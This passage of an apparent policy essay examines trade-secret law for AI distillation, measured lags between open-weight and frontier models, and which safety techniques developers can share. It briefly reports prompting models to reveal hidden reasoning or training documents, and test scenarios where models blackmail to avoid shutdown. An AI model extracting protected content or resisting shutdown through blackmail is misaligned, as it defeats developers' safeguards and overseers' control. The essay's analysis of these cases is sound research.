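The main argument that distillation is lawful is that it is a form of reverse engineering, which the DTSA permits. A customer who pays for a model, asks it questions and studies the answers seems to be examining a product obtained honestly. The developer also chooses to show those answers to anyone with an account, which makes it hard to call them secret.

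Breach of contract is the easiest claim to make. Toner reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all concluded that the activity they detected violated their terms of service. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, and a company that trains on answers bought from an intermediary may never have accepted the terms. A developer would also have to prove how much money it lost and enforce a judgment against a company in China.

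Breaching a contract does not automatically turn reverse engineering into misappropriation, because a promise not to build a competing product is not a promise to keep a secret. Using false identities strengthens the developer's case, since misrepresentation counts as improper means. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts Anthropic mentioned could therefore matter more in court than the 16 million exchanges.

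The amount copied can also matter. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), the defendants had used a bot to copy millions of life-insurance quotes that a company let people look up for free. A federal appeals court held that this could be misappropriation even though each quote was public, because the secret was the database as a whole and the bot had captured a large part of it. An AI developer could argue the same about a competitor that collects millions of its model's answers.

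The analogy works only if the developer can identify a secret that the competitor obtained, and the candidates differ a good deal.

| Possible secret | Does distillation obtain it? | Prospects of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | No, the student develops its own | Poor |
| Training recipe | Only by inference, if at all | Poor |
| Training data | Possibly, if the answers recreate part of it | Open |
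| Hidden reasoning | Yes, if the competitor gets the model to reveal it | Better, because the developer took steps to hide it |
| Visible answers | Yes | Weak for single answers, open for a very large collection |

Toner says that distillation "could potentially" count as acquiring a trade secret by improper means, to the extent that it lets a competitor recreate a developer's training data. Hidden reasoning looks like a stronger basis for a claim, because the developer deliberately keeps it from users. The agencies accuse Chinese companies of extracting reasoning, but a developer would still have to show that its precautions were reasonable if clever questions could get around them.

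Since the accused companies are abroad, an American developer would also have to show that an act furthering the misappropriation took place in the United States. Requests to an American data centre might be enough, but a court would have to decide.

For now, developers depend more on technical barriers. They block users by region, close suspicious accounts and look for unusual patterns of use. The agencies recommend that developers also share information with one another and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers to make the resulting training data less useful. Toner warns that strict measures would also catch legitimate customers. She reports that company lawyers advise limiting information sharing for fear of antitrust liability, and asks the Justice Department to clarify that companies may cooperate against distillation.

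### Finding the same method independently

Trade-secret law does not prohibit a competitor from working out a method by itself. The release of a new model may still help the competitor by revealing that the method exists.

An example with invented numbers shows why this is valuable. Suppose a company could test ten ideas for $5 million each, and a method that works would be worth $100 million. If the company sees only a 20 percent chance that any of the ideas will work, its expected gain is $20 million, too little to justify a search that may cost $50 million. Then a competitor releases a model that clearly uses such a method. If the company is now 90 percent sure that one of its ten ideas will work, the expected gain rises to $90 million and the search is worth paying for. The company still doesn't know which idea is right, but a hint that ruled out half of them would halve the maximum cost.

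OpenAI's release of o1 showed what was possible and gave some hints about how to achieve it. The company announced that it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, and that results improved with more training and more time to think. It did not explain what it had rewarded or how. Other researchers tried several approaches, including scoring individual steps and searching through possible continuations, both of which later failed at DeepSeek. DeepSeek's R1 appeared just over four months after the first version of o1 and roughly matched it on mathematics. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes R1 as the open model that surpassed o1.

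Moonshot published its reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same week as R1. Its report also described reinforcement learning without step-by-step scoring or elaborate search. Two companies had arrived at similar and fairly simple methods, which suggests that the rest was not very hard to find once a developer knew reinforcement learning could produce such a model. Mark Chen, a head of research at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

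The US agencies' claim that DeepSeek trained R1 on American models' outputs casts some doubt on this account. DeepSeek has denied copying reasoning examples from OpenAI but acknowledged that the web pages in its training data may have included text from other companies' models. The best evidence for DeepSeek is R1-Zero, whose reinforcement learning used problems with checkable answers and needed no examples of another model's reasoning. DeepSeek may have taken outputs for other purposes, but distillation alone does not explain how that experiment worked.

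The method became far cheaper to repeat after DeepSeek published it. Within days, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley reproduced its central effect in a small model that learned to solve number puzzles, for about $30 in computing time. The model was far less capable than a frontier model, but the reproduction let many more people study the method.

Independent discovery is limited mainly by the computing power needed to run experiments and the skilled staff needed to interpret them. A company with neither gains little from a vague hint. The original developer can make the search harder by saying less about its methods, as OpenAI did with o1, but it can hide the existence of a breakthrough only by keeping the model off the market and forgoing the revenue from selling it.

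## How far behind followers are, and whether the estimate carries over

Know-how leaves a developer through employees, papers, model outputs and independent discovery, so nobody can observe the total flow. Evaluators can measure the resulting capability lag, which is the time between a leading model reaching a level of performance and a follower matching it. Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight and Chinese models four to eight months behind. Trade-secret law may account for part of that lag, but a shortage of computing power probably accounts for more.

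### How evaluators measure the lag

AI models soon reach full marks on any single test, so the research institute Epoch AI tracks progress by combining many tests in its Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The gap between the two dates averaged four months, up from three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025.

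"Not significantly better" is a lenient condition. The researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the test scores, and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leader in at least 5 percent of them. If they had required the model's best-estimate score to be higher than the leader's, the lag would have been six months.

The estimated lag also depends on the starting date. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, slightly above GPT-5 and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in November 2025 and scored 153.5. Kimi was eight months behind counting from the release of GPT-5, the older model it matched, but five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which had clearly passed that level. Epoch AI uses the second method, which tends to give shorter lags.

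CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from school testing. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and uses the pattern of successes and failures to estimate a capability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task. The chance that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(δⱼ − θᵢ))

so a model has even odds on a task whose difficulty equals its capability. On the scale that CAISI derives from this, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 in April 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That means GPT-5.5 would solve about 93 percent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

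According to DeepSeek's own results, the same model was only two months behind. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. CAISI had committed to its tests before seeing the results, so it did not pick them because DeepSeek did badly on them.

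*How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyzes 17 tests, finds the same pattern, with open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private tests and 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can tune models to public tests, so the private figures are probably closer to the lag users would notice. Epoch AI acknowledges that its four-month estimate may be too low for this reason.

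### What the newest figures show

Governments pay particular attention to the lag in hacking skills, because it gives defenders time to prepare before anyone can download a model as capable as the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, the UK's AI Security Institute gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model from November 2025. The institute concludes that the lag is now four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

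CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) finds a similar lag in hacking and a longer one overall. *How far behind is open-source AI* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which relies on different tests. The later results come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its studies on the subject.

| Source and date | Follower | What the tests cover | Lag |
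|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | Broad index | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter condition |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, partly private tests | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields, partly private tests | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 months |
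| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Furniture assembly from photographs | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The October figure is higher than CAISI's four months for GLM-5.2, but the two evaluators used different tests, so the gap may not have widened over the summer. AISI had warned that its result did not predict how soon open-weight models would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that were unusually large advances in hacking ability.

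Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also largely describe the gap between Chinese and American developers. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the gap at only 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026), but that is a difference in scores, which can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores rise.

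Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one comparison of front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But government testing, reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it significantly below the newest frontier models at hacking. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, put the model at least four months behind, with a median guess of six. He added that this is fewer months than before but that "the months are denser now", meaning that developers achieve more in each. The gap in capability can therefore grow even if the lag in months stays the same.

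The leading American developers are much closer to one another. These are the best scores of four of them in the data that Epoch AI published in May:

| Developer | Best model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | 155.1 |

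Anthropic's score in April was almost the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 six weeks earlier. Meta's was close to Anthropic's score from two months before. xAI was further behind, as its Grok 4 of July 2025 matched OpenAI's o3, which was then nearly three months old. The uncertainty ranges of the four scores in the table overlap, so their exact order means little. The leader also changes. Google was briefly ahead in February, and by June Anthropic's Fable 5 had the top score on the Artificial Analysis index, according to yaroslavvb.

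All these comparisons depend on when companies choose to release a model. A developer that keeps its best model for internal use looks further behind, or less far ahead, than it is. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* argues that the average also hides a cycle in which a leading developer finds something new and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did, copy it and close the gap. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 are an example of this cycle.

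Followers can also match a model's capability without matching its safeguards. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten tasks that involved building a working attack on software, and the model refused none of them. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. We therefore can't infer from the capability lag how quickly safety techniques spread, or whether a follower wants to use them.

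### Knowing the recipe and having the chips

A follower may take six months to match a leader because it needs that long to discover the method, or because it learns the method on the first day but waits six months for enough computing power. Trade-secret law affects only the first kind of delay, but test scores would show the same six-month lag in both cases.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether better knowledge can make up for fewer chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) cites a White House report that puts the American share of the world's computing power at 74 percent.

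A follower that learned the whole recipe on the day of a competitor's release would still have to train a model. If the training run takes three months, the leader has three more months to improve. The follower also has to run experiments, because a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more computing power on experiments than on final training runs. Epoch AI treats this as evidence that copying doesn't remove most of the cost of research. The two companies may also be testing their own ideas, but companies with a full list of their competitors' failed experiments would presumably need to run fewer themselves.

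Copying can be quick when the follower has enough resources. After Google DeepMind showed in 2020 that its AlphaFold 2 program could predict the shapes of proteins, a small academic team built a rival within seven months from limited public information. The rival scored about 80 percent on a measure of accuracy on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Epoch AI also reports a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the idea behind o1 about two weeks after OpenAI announced it. If that is true, secrecy about the method barely delayed a well-funded competitor.

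Know-how also flows from followers to leaders. A leader can read a follower's papers, download its models and hire its staff, so knowledge that spreads freely doesn't necessarily narrow the gap. Leaders can also pay researchers more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for cost of living.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why a recipe may be worth less to a company with few chips. The paper tries to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The researchers removed individual improvements from small models to see how much each had contributed. These improvements and others described in the literature explained a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the rest came from the switch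 to the transformer, whose advantage over the previous design grows with the computing power used.

Suppose a secret method halves the cost of a small training run but cuts the cost of a very large one by 90 percent. A follower that steals the method but can afford only the small run gets a twofold gain, while the leader gets a tenfold gain. Even a complete leak of such a method would leave much of the leader's advantage in place.

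A shortage of chips can also lead to useful inventions. Attention, the part of a language model that relates each piece of text to the others, takes a lot of computation when texts are long. An analyst whom Osmonbekov interviewed said that Chinese developers had found ways to simplify this calculation by an order of magnitude because they couldn't just buy more chips. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power used for o1, although its figure for o1 is speculative. It also thinks that training on a leader's outputs may let a follower use several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less.

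The institute concludes that computing power matters most for competing at the frontier, but admits that its evidence is limited. A forecast from Moonshot supports this conclusion. The company usually releases a major model every six months, and it expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses access to computing power abroad, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Its knowledge of training would be unchanged. Moonshot has an interest in keeping that access, and an interval between releases is not the same as a lag behind a competitor. Still, the delay it expects from losing chips is about as long as its present lag.

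### What the spread of GPT-3 showed

An older case separates knowledge from resources fairly well. OpenAI published GPT-3, then by far the best-known large language model, in May 2020. Its paper described the design and much of the training, so followers had less to discover than they do about a frontier model today. But Meta did not release OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to reproduce GPT-3 and share the result with researchers, until May 2022, almost two years later. Epoch AI estimates that the two models used similar amounts of computing power.

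Ben Cottier concluded in *Understanding the Diffusion of Large Language Models* (2022) that access to computing power had been the main obstacle to building models like GPT-3, followed by a shortage of people with the right engineering skills. Outsiders had to wait two years to obtain such a model, but the most capable competitor needed less time, because some companies had trained comparable models sooner and kept them private.

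An open reproduction of GPT-3 took almost two years even though OpenAI had published much of the recipe, whereas DeepSeek needed just over four months to follow o1, whose recipe OpenAI kept secret. By 2024, far more companies had money, chips and experienced staff, and DeepSeek could start from a strong language model it had already trained. More secrecy alone would have made the second lag longer, so the much shorter lag suggests that the number of capable competitors matters more than how much the leader publishes.

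### Whether the estimate applies to AI

Wang's estimate of 27 to 51 percent comes from comparing states with and without the UTSA, which can't be done for frontier AI. California adopted the act in 1985 and the DTSA now covers the whole country, so the lags that evaluators measure already include any delay the statutes cause. Adding 27 percent to today's lag would count that delay twice. One could only ask how much shorter the lag would be if the law were weaker.

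The estimate measures how strongly companies respond to their peers' research, not how soon. Suppose a follower used to learn all ten of a leader's new methods after six months. Under a stricter law, it might take nine months to learn all ten, or it might learn seven after six months and never find the other three. Either change could reduce its patents by the same amount in yearly data. But the delay would make its models three months later, while the missing methods might leave them worse until it found substitutes.

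Wang's figure is an average over thousands of listed companies in the years up to 2015. In AI, a few developers lead, so one company's decision can change the whole flow of know-how, as DeepSeek's did when it published its reasoning method. Wang's average is little help in predicting such a decision.

The law can also have less effect when several leaders know the same method, because a follower needs to learn it from only one of them. Suppose four developers know a method and each has a 50 percent chance of leaking it within a year. The chance that at least one leaks it is 94 percent. If the law makes each leak 27 percent less likely, that chance falls only to 84 percent, and if it makes each leak 51 percent less likely, to 68 percent. These numbers are invented, and the argument doesn't apply to a method that only one company knows. But leading models are so close in performance that their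 developers probably know many of the same methods.

The followers' location also makes Wang's estimate harder to apply. Wang studied companies on US stock markets, which American courts can easily reach, while most of the followers in the 2026 measurements are in China, where an American judgment is hard to enforce. The law can still deter people inside the United States, as the conviction of the Google engineer Linwei Ding shows. But it probably restrains start-ups in the United States more than developers in China, so its main effect could be to slow American followers, including any that compete with Chinese companies.

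Some of the conditions in Wang's study also exist in AI, and a few are stronger there. AI developers can hide their training processes, their researchers change jobs often, and they spend heavily on research. Trade-secret law therefore plausibly reduces spillovers in AI too. Wang's finding is better evidence for the direction of this effect than for its size, which is uncertain even for the companies in the study.

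### An illustrative calculation

A rough calculation can show how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose that without trade-secret statutes a follower would be six months behind, and that the lag grows in proportion as the flow of know-how shrinks. If the flow halves, for instance, the lag doubles. Let s be the share of the flow that the law affects and c the proportion by which the law cuts that share. Then

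lag with the law = 6 / (1 − s × c)

If hiring carries 30 percent of the flow and the law affects only hiring, a 27 percent cut in the flow through hiring reduces the total flow by 8 percent and raises the lag to 6.5 months. A 51 percent cut reduces the total by 15 percent and raises the lag to 7.1 months. If the law cut every route by the same percentages, the lag would be 8.2 or 12.2 months, but this is hard to believe because trade-secret law permits some of the routes.

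The calculation so far assumes that missing knowledge causes the whole lag. If training a model takes three of the six months, better or worse access to know-how changes only the other three.

| Assumption | Cut of 27 percent | Cut of 51 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Law affects hiring only, whole lag depends on know-how | 6.5 months | 7.1 months |
| Law affects hiring only, three months are training time | 6.3 months | 6.5 months |
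| Law affects every route, whole lag depends on know-how | 8.2 months | 12.2 months |
| Law affects every route, three months are training time | 7.1 months | 9.1 months |

Today's lag already includes the law's effect, so it is more useful to work backwards and estimate what the lag would be without the statutes. This example assumes that a follower is now six months behind and that the whole lag depends on know-how. If the law affects only hiring, the lag without the statutes would be 5.5 months for the smaller cut and 5.1 for the larger one. If the law affects every route, it would be 4.4 or 2.9 months.

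If the law works only through hiring, it changes the lag by at most about a month. Evaluators could not detect such an effect in their current data, because the choice of statistical condition changes the lag in Epoch AI's index by two months. The 30 percent share may be too high for Chinese followers because, as Epoch AI notes, most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. It could well be too low for neighbouring companies in California.

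### Data that would replace the assumptions

The most useful missing number is the share of know-how that spreads by each route. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) propose separating the progress that comes from China's own chips, talent and data from the progress that comes from the United States through several routes: smuggled chips, distillation, purchased training tasks, espionage, returning researchers and the help that American models give to Chinese engineers. They want to know how large the gap would be if American developers slowed down. That can't be worked out from the usual lag estimate, because a follower that depends on American models would slow down too. The same division would help in assessing the effect of trade-secret law, which matters a lot for espionage and returning researchers, has a doubtful effect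 on distillation, and has none on a country's own chips.

Estimating the shares would require records that companies keep private. For a sample of important methods, an investigator would need to know when the leader first used each one, when each competitor adopted it, how the competitor learned of it, and how much computing power each company had at the time. Companies might give such records to a trusted third party under a confidentiality agreement, but admitting that a method came from a competitor's former employee would be legally dangerous. Staff surveys might therefore produce more honest answers, especially about old methods that no longer have commercial value.

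The law's effect on hiring needs separate evidence. Researchers could compare how often engineers moved between particular companies before and after a prominent lawsuit, such as xAI's against OpenAI, and check whether the new employers adopted fewer of the old employers' methods afterward. Public career profiles would show when engineers moved, but not which methods their new employers adopted.

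The link between know-how and lag might be easier to study abroad. If new export restrictions cut off Moonshot's foreign computing power, the company would have the same know-how but access to fewer chips, so any extra delay in its next models would help show how much of the lag is due to computing power. The test would be imperfect because the United States is also trying to restrict distillation, which could also delay the models.

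## Which safety techniques can be shared without revealing the training recipe

Other developers can adopt a safety technique only if they discover it themselves or are told enough to reproduce it. A written description is enough for some techniques, but others work only as part of a particular way of training a model, so a developer can't explain them without explaining the training.

The table starts with the techniques that reveal least about the training recipe and ends with those that reveal most.

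| Technique | What a competitor needs to reproduce it | What that reveals about the recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification of behaviour | The text | Almost nothing |
| Test suites and evaluation methods | The tasks and scoring rules | Little, unless the tasks also serve for training |
| Misuse classifiers | Definitions of what to block and a way to generate examples | Little, because the classifier is separate from the model |
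| Interpretability tools | The method, and access to its own model's internals | Minor details of the model's design |
| Filtering of training data | The filter, and its side effects on the model | Possibly part of the data mixture |
| Alignment training | The examples, tasks and rewards, and how they fit with other training | Much of the later training |
| Readable reasoning | Everything in training that influences how the model writes its reasoning | Possibly most of the reinforcement learning |

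*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) concludes that hostile states could safely share research on common protocols and methods for verifying AI systems. That fits the upper part of the table, since a protocol for checking a model doesn't explain how to build one.

### Specifications and tests

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its general-access models, and anyone, including a competitor, may copy it for any purpose without asking. In its January announcement, Anthropic said Claude uses the constitution to produce training data, including material that teaches its contents, conversations where it is relevant, responses that follow it, and rankings of possible responses. The announcement doesn't give the amount of each kind of data, the prompts used to produce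 it, or when in training it is used.

Keeping the text secret might not have worked anyway. According to the software developer Simon Willison (2026), the user Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a long document about its values in late 2025, and Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the company had used the document in training. Hrdy's doubt about protecting what users can extract by prompting would apply here. But the recited text did not reveal how Anthropic had trained the model on it.

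OpenAI has published its own specification, the Model Spec, since 2024. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it "an interface, not an implementation" and says OpenAI tries to leave out the exact training recipe for a behaviour, because the recipe may change even when the desired behaviour does not. This reason concerns good drafting rather than secrecy, but competitors still learn little about the recipe from the document.

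OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, reorganised the specification around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report, OpenAI acknowledged that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version and said it was exploring new training methods. This suggests that training models to follow the specification is harder than writing it.

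A developer can also publish a method for instilling a specification. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), released with code, describes training a model on artificial documents about its specification, after the main stage of training and before the model learns from examples of good behaviour. Two models that then received identical examples adopted different values, depending on which specification their documents had discussed. Most of the paper's authors work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, so the company was willing to disclose at least part of what the January announcement left out.

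Tests are nearly as easy to share. In March 2026, OpenAI released Model Spec Evals, a set of scenarios that checks as many statements in the Spec as possible with a small number of examples. The release did not include OpenAI's more targeted assessments, such as those of truthfulness and specific safety risks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) prints the entire prompt for its measure. A competitor needs only that prompt and any capable language model to apply the measure to another model's written reasoning.

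But a test with an automatic score can also serve as a training task, and developers guard their training tasks. Publishing a test can also spoil it. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling one of its own tests, in which a model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. Sonnet 4.5 almost stopped blackmailing in the test, but in very different situations it still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on those scenarios. A competitor that received the test could make the same mistake of training on similar scenarios, so a developer may prefer to share some tests privately and withhold others.

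### Classifiers and probes

A misuse classifier is a separate program that reads conversations and flags dangerous ones. Anthropic built one for nuclear weapons with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), whose staff tested Claude for a year and then gave the company a list of warning signs to base it on. In a test on hundreds of artificial prompts, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful ones and flagged no harmless ones, but in real use it wrongly flagged some conversations about Middle East news.

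Anthropic described how it built and tested the classifier, and said it would share the approach through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It did not publish the list of warning signs, presumably because the list would help someone evade the classifier. To build a similar classifier, a competitor would need that list, or its own from the NNSA, but would not need to know how Anthropic trained Claude.

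Writing the definitions that a classifier applies can take a lot of work. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a harassment definition of more than 300 lines. The researchers use the same document to generate the classifier's prompts, guidelines for human labellers and a test suite, so a company that shared it would give others several tools.

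*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general system that Anthropic built to counter attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A classifier that needs little compute screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones to a more accurate classifier that needs more. The final version uses a fortieth of the compute of a single large classifier that reads everything. It flags 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, compared with 0.38 percent for an earlier system.

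This system also includes an interpretability tool, meaning a method for examining what happens inside a model. As a language model processes text, it produces lists of internal numbers called activations. A linear probe uses them to estimate the probability that a conversation is harmful:

p = σ(W · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of activations at one point in the text, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers find the numbers W and b by training the probe on labelled conversations. During training, they average the scores of several neighbouring words or word parts before applying σ, so one odd word does not decide the result. Suppose one word scores 8 and the 15 around it each score −2. That word alone would give a probability above 99.9 percent, but the average of all 16 scores gives about 20 percent.

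Anthropic's values for W would be useless to a competitor, because another model's activations have different meanings, but the competitor could use the formula and the averaging method to train its own probe. A paper that names the layers a probe reads reveals a little about the model's design, but nothing about its training data or rewards. For an intermediate version of the system, Cunningham and colleagues identify the smaller classifier only as an internal model about a third the size of the larger one. A competitor could substitute a small model of its own.

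The public version of Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) leaves out proprietary company information. It also leaves out details that could help attackers, an omission unrelated to trade secrets.

### Filtering the training data

A developer can remove text on dangerous subjects before training, so the model never learns from it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) applies this to open-weight models, whose users can retrain them to remove other safeguards. The paper includes prompts for rewriting scientific documents as lectures and multiple-choice exams, with a placeholder where the worked examples go.

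A competitor that wants to filter dangerous text out of its training data needs a rule for what to remove. A developer can share its rule without listing the data that remains, but the filter's side effects are harder to explain without describing that data. Removing papers on dangerous viruses may make a model worse at medicine, by an amount that depends on how much other biology is in the training data. The developer could publish the filter and the change in medical test scores but keep its data mixture private. The competitor would then have to measure the loss again on its own data, perhaps by training one model with the filter and one without.

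Other methods are more closely tied to training. In 2026 Anthropic published a study of a method that confines knowledge with both harmful and legitimate uses to separate modules of a model, which a developer can switch on or off. A competitor could not add such modules to a finished model. It would have to plan for them before pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from text, and might need to know how they affected the rest of training.

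### Alignment training

Alignment training teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced blackmail, sabotage and similar behaviour in tests. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of the test scenarios. Training on about 10,000 examples in which a model behaved well in similar situations reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

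A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the model for advice, worked equally well. Kutasov and colleagues list all six steps they used to produce the examples and report what happened when they left some out. Without the last step, in which Claude rewrites each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate was 19 percent. The disclosure is unusually useful because it includes negative know-how, or knowledge of what doesn't work.

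The researchers disclosed less about reinforcement learning. They reported that describing software tools in the training tasks improved the model's behaviour, even though it never needed the tools, but they did not give the full set of tasks, their proportions or the rewards that Anthropic uses for its products. They warned that their methods do not replace good reinforcement learning, and that other companies may find that undocumented details matter.

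Researchers outside Anthropic can still build something similar. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a pipeline based on these two Anthropic publications. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, on artificial documents and on answers that followed a constitution. They then ran 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether each answer complied. They chose their own judge and mixed in public mathematics, programming and chat tasks. This shows that the published parts are usable, but not that the pipeline would work as well on a frontier model.

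When alignment training is a separate final stage, a developer can disclose all of it. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) gives the objective, every setting, the prompts and the rule for choosing among saved versions of the model. One copy of the model sees a constitution before each question, and a second copy learns to imitate the first copy's answers without seeing the constitution. The training changes only a small set of weights added to the original model, so a reader can repeat it without knowing how the original was trained.

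A frontier developer has more trouble separating its safety techniques from the rest of its training recipe. Kutasov and colleagues explain that developers are rapidly adding reinforcement-learning tasks meant to make models more capable, and that the usual safety examples may not keep working as those tasks change. A competitor that copied the safety examples but used different capability tasks might get a different result. To predict that result, it would need to know about the developer's capability tasks, which are among the most valuable parts of the recipe.

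### How human feedback became a commercial method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, shows how hard it can be to tell in advance whether a technique is for safety or for profit. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model that gives each answer a score r. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

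If answer A scores one point higher than answer B, people should prefer A about 73 percent of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. OpenAI published the method, so any competitor could use it. The comparisons, the instructions to the people making them, and what the developer has learned about when to stop training could all remain private.

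Paul Christiano, who began working on RLHF at OpenAI in 2017, wanted a basic way to make models act on human judgements that are hard to put into a formula. In 2023 he defended this work against the charge that it had mainly sped up AI. He argued that researchers had to try simple solutions before tackling harder alignment problems, and that more ambitious methods use many of the same parts. He thought RLHF was not yet very important commercially, that training on good example answers worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway. He roughly guessed that his own work had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

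His main critic pointed to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier and which reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023. The critic attributed most of its advantage over GPT-3 to RLHF and guessed that it had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. The critic also doubted that RLHF had been bound to spread, because no major developer except Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded, had set up its own version in the meantime. But the critic overlooked DeepMind, which had described Sparrow, a chatbot trained with human feedback, in September 2022.

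Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much language models had improved. In comparisons, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF had shown real but modest gains over an earlier one trained on good answers. The critic later cited Microsoft's erratic Bing chatbot as an example of a product without RLHF. But the critic was guessing how Microsoft had trained it, and others thought the company had just done the simpler training badly.

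Christiano and the critic disagreed less about the numbers than it first seemed. The critic put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so $10 billion would be 2 to 5 percent of the total, which Christiano found plausible. Christiano estimated that the release of ChatGPT had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, and the critic estimated eight to 16 weeks. Neither estimate separates the effect of RLHF from that of the chat interface or the stronger underlying model.

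Christiano was probably right that other companies would have adopted the method eventually. The critic has the stronger argument about the method's commercial importance, because a company can sell a chatbot to the public only if it reliably follows instructions and rarely embarrasses its maker. OpenAI could hardly have known in 2017 how important the method would be. A developer that publishes an alignment method today may also be giving away something that turns out to be valuable, and a cautious developer may withhold methods that would never have become valuable.

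### Reading a model's reasoning

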